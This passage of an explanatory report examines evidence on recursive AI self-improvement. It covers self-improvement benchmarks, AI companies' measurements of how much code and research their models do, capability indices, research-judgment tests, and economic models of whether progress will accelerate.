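Of the 263 submissions with a change that the team could classify, 141 altered only settings such as training length or learning rate. The other 122 changed the learning method itself (what or how the model learns), and they averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems were more likely to try such changes, so the difference doesn't show that trying them improves scores. The share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning-effort setting to 64% at the highest.

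A narrow solution can score well even when the evaluator is hidden. On a puzzle task meant for reinforcement learning, the perfect scores came from agents that generated many puzzles and trained the model to copy the right moves. This is a sensible way to master the puzzle, but it isn't a better reinforcement-learning algorithm that later models could use for other work. Excluding this task, the two averages were 0.182 and 0.128.

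### From the same game to a different one

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far self-improvement carries over. It used six games, and for most of them a program generates new levels at a chosen difficulty. Three methods each improved an agent on one game at a time, giving 18 combinations of method and game. The methods were ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons; AHE, which edits the agent's prompts, tools and harness; and hyperagents. The model's weights stayed fixed.

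| Test after self-improvement | Agents that improved |
|---|---|
| Levels the agent had already played | 10 of 18 |
| New levels, same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder levels | 14 of 18 |
| A different game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| A game that needs a different ability (hyperagents only) | 5 of 8 |

The gains usually carried over to new levels, but not reliably to new games. Of the 18 agents that moved to a related game, nine improved, seven got worse and two stayed the same. Some of the improvements were large. A hyperagent that had practised only a combat game scored 1.191 on a farming game, slightly more than the 1.179 scored by one that had practised farming. Most of these comparisons use few levels, so the counts are more informative than any single score.

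The study also tested whether a changing set of levels helps. On new combat levels, hyperagents that had practised on varied levels scored 1.433, while those that had practised on one repeated level scored 0.772. Steadily raising the difficulty didn't bring a further gain in combat. On the hardest levels, agents trained that way scored 1.080, compared with 1.314 for agents that had practised on random medium-difficulty levels. In another game, rising difficulty helped on medium levels but not on hard ones.

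None of the 915 lessons and changes that the agents kept in the main experiment concerned the procedure for making improvements, even though hyperagents were free to edit it. In a side experiment that explicitly allowed such edits, they made up 20% to 45% of what the agents kept. With one model, the score on the combat game was 1.326 when the procedure could change and 1.207 when it couldn't. This slightly favours the third condition, but the result comes from one game and there was no swap test.

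## How AI companies use current models to build their successors

AI companies run the largest version of the loop. A company trains a model, tests it on a broad range of benchmarks, uses it to help build the next one, and repeats the process. People are still involved at every stage. They choose the research directions, decide which tests matter and approve the large training runs, so the process is less automated than the LessWrong plan. But the companies apply it to whole general-purpose models, and each generation has done more of the design work.

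### What the companies count

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the tracing has gaps and the code not traced to Claude includes files generated by other software.

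The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, has modelled what the increase could mean. If coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and the other half, such as planning and reading results, has to keep pace with it, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that the other work has sped up too, or that engineers now produce code they wouldn't have thought worth writing before. Anthropic gives examples of such code, including more than 800 bug fixes in one month that would have taken a person about four years.

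In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time, as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Some outside academics were unimpressed by the evidence as a whole. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, quoted in Scientific American, described the big companies as jumping on a "hype train".

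In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added an estimate of how much of the research Claude does. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", and can do most of a task from start to finish on a general instruction while a person supervises.

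In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic got these numbers by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

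According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If Claude overrates its own independence, another copy of Claude may well do the same. The jump from 1% to 26% also partly reflects the use of a cut-off. If many kinds of task are just below AL4, a modest improvement in the model can move many of them above it within a few months. The level also describes only who does the work, not how much faster or better the research gets.

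Other companies have published less. In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*. Elon Musk said in March that each of xAI's models is built by the one before it, though not yet fully automatically. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that a mild form of this has gone on for years, with researchers using one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

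In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues reviewed the public evidence in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a report for the American research institute RAND. They found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting on how much of the improvement in new models comes from an AI's ideas. That share is the most important missing number for judging whether recursive self-improvement works, because a company could have Claude write all its code and still depend on people for every good idea.

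### One scale for many benchmarks

The second condition is that gains carry over to tasks outside the suite. Companies test their models on dozens of benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines such results into a single number. It treats a benchmark rather like an exam question with its own difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability around that difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from a large table of results. Two models can therefore be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were run on.

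On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 150 on the index should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, and one at 174 should score 92%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 120, the same three models would score 95%, 98% and 99.5%. The easier benchmark hardly separates them, so the index relies on harder ones as models improve.

A single number can summarise many tests only because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Statisticians call an underlying variable that explains such a pattern a common factor. If there is one, selecting models on a broad suite of tests should also help with tasks outside it.

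Suppose a common factor accounts for half of the variation in every benchmark's scores, and the other half is specific to each benchmark. A model that scores one standard deviation above average on one benchmark will, on average, score 0.5 standard deviations above average on a new one. If it is instead one standard deviation above average on the mean of ten benchmarks, the expected lead on the new one rises to 0.67. As more benchmarks are added, this figure approaches 0.71. Using more benchmarks therefore helps, as the LessWrong commenter expected, and about ten varied ones provide most of the benefit.

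A weak point in this reasoning is that the common factor describes models that companies have already built. Those models differ greatly in size and amount of training data, and a larger model with more data tends to be better at nearly everything. In a search like ASI-ARCH, all the candidates have about the same size and the same data, so the main source of the common factor is missing. ASI-ARCH's finalists kept little more than a third of their average gain on the six new tasks. A company that trained its models specifically for popular benchmarks could also weaken the correlation by raising the part of each score that is peculiar to the benchmark.

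Leading models' scores on the index rose about 20 points in the year to November 2026, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of November 2025, scored about 154. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, a record, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards.

But scores can rise faster for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier speed-up in April 2024, when Claude was still writing only a tiny share of Anthropic's code. The best score then grew nearly twice as fast as before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning.

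### Good averages and unreliable work

Epoch AI tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to *Our latest work* (November 2026). These tasks are closer to a held-out test than another benchmark would be, since Epoch AI needed the work done anyway.

One possible reason is inconsistency. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of the company's coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions. In about one session in four that month, Claude still needed correction or didn't clearly succeed.

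Even a much lower error rate adds up over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, will finish a five-step job without a mistake 86% of the time and a 50-step job only 22% of the time. Designing an AI system takes many more than 50 steps. An agent can catch some mistakes by running its code, but it may misread an experiment without noticing, and that mistake may affect everything that follows.

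### Running experiments and judging ideas

Companies give each new model the same research tests as the last, so they have some evidence about the third condition, that higher-scoring systems are better designers.

Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The starting code and the checks on the result stay the same. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against reading them as real gains in training speed. The comparison between models is more useful. It resembles a swap test on one small part of AI development, where people set the goal and the scoring. However, none of these models was building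 a successor, unlike the two designers in AIDE²'s ignition test.

Models do much worse when they have to judge ideas without trying them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to rate them. At first, agreement between the researchers was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% after they discussed their differences in pairs and the team kept only the ratings that people felt strongly about. The team also kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. On the 92 pairs that remained, an independent researcher would pick the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

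The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal in 55 of 92 pairs (60%). Guessing would get 46 right, give or take about five, so this result is barely distinguishable from luck. Nearly all the other models, including some of the strongest, were close to chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

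The benchmark is small, and its answer key consists of researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so a model that disagrees with the researchers might occasionally be right. Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it.

Feedback probably explains the contrast with Anthropic's speed-up test. In that test a model can run the code, time it and change its approach, while in TASTE it has to predict what will matter. When they discussed designing an AI in the LessWrong exchange, the commenter was thinking of the first kind of task and the computer scientist was thinking of the second.

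Anthropic also tested models' research judgment on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path. It asked the models what they would have done at that point, and another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choices. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already good, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

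Claude has also run a whole project. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. Lion had the same trouble with scale, though it came from a much simpler search.

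### When each improvement speeds up the next

The fourth condition is that each round of improvement yields enough to sustain the next. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard economic model of innovation to show why one might not follow.

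The model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a given level of performance takes less computing to reach. Better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Research effort produces these improvements, and the improvements produce more capable models, which add to the research effort. Meanwhile the easy ideas run out. Progress keeps accelerating by itself, with no extra people or chips, if

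(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is low when ideas are getting harder to find.

Here is an example on each side of the threshold. In both, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the last, so the return to research is 1. The first doubling takes 12 months.

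| | Below the threshold | Above it |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling multiplies research effort by | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Product of the three terms | 0.58 | 1.32 |
| Months for the first four doublings | 12, 16, 21, 28 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |

In the first case, the work doubles but the effort rises by only half, so each doubling takes a third longer than the one before. In the second, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, so in the model an infinite number of doublings fit into five years. That can't happen, so something the example leaves out would have to prevent it.

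Even in the slower case, AI shortens the second doubling from 24 months to 16. A company can therefore move much faster because of AI and still be below the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how close AI progress is to sustaining its own acceleration, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. To sustain it, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that multiplies productivity by 2.4, compared with the roughly 4 needed. The 9% estimate relies on shaky reports of how much AI helps engineers, and the researchers see signs that the gain per point has been increasing.

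In a July 2026 METR note, two of the researchers describe the calibration as "very loose". They list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

The model also allows for narrow acceleration. In its equations, the loop depends only on AI getting better at finding better algorithms. AI systems might become superb at tasks that a computer can score, including much of their own development, while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. The fourth condition would then hold without the second.

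### Experiments take chips

Research takes experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models. Most of the rest went into experiments.

If experiments don't get any faster, they limit the whole process. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law:

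overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. If half of a project is waiting for experiments and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. If AI makes the other half instant, the project still goes only twice as fast. Anthropic has already met a version of this, since its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

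Choosing experiments better reduces the limit. If a designer needed only half as much computing to learn the same thing, and its experiments therefore took half as long, the project in the example would go 3.3 times as fast instead of 1.8. More capable models also earn more money, which pays for more chips, though building data centres takes longer than changing an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing was inconclusive.

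Without a good measurement, people have to guess how much a faster workforce speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require about ten times the labour speedup it had observed, or roughly a 40-fold speedup if the observed one was fourfold, the median answer from its staff. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, puts the required speedup at about fivefold. If progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour, a workforce that is four times as fast makes progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

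METR tried to settle the question with access to Anthropic's private data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the difference. METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

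The upper half of that range would surprise anyone who accepted Anthropic's cautious estimate. But according to METR, much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Outsiders also can't check the evidence about bottlenecks, which matters most for the fourth condition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

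### How soon the loop could close

After reading METR's findings, Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear. Musk gave a similar timeline in March when he said, according to the Los Angeles Times, that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027.

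Some recent forecasts look too cautious compared with METR's estimate. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. By contrast, Giansiracusa, another academic whom Scientific American quotes on Anthropic's June article, expects AI to keep progressing but says that progress may or may not speed up.

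Progress will probably be fastest in the parts of AI research where results can be checked easily and reliably. For example, an AI trying to make a training program faster can test many changes and see at once which ones helped. But a company may need months and a large training run to find out whether it chose a good research direction. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and they put architecture design, where the LessWrong plan began, among the harder cases.

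Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London who has long worked on evolutionary design, made a related objection in "The Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence" (2018). He argued that intelligence grows only in response to new challenges, so a system can't become more intelligent just by rewriting itself. Someone or something has to keep supplying harder tests, and more capable systems take longer to test properly. Testing could therefore limit how fast systems improve, even if new designs are produced quickly.

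METR found that Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Proof checking is an exception to Bentley's rule, since checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one. AI systems can also help write new tests, but someone still has to judge whether those tests measure the right thing. The models in TASTE did little better than chance at a similar kind of judgment.
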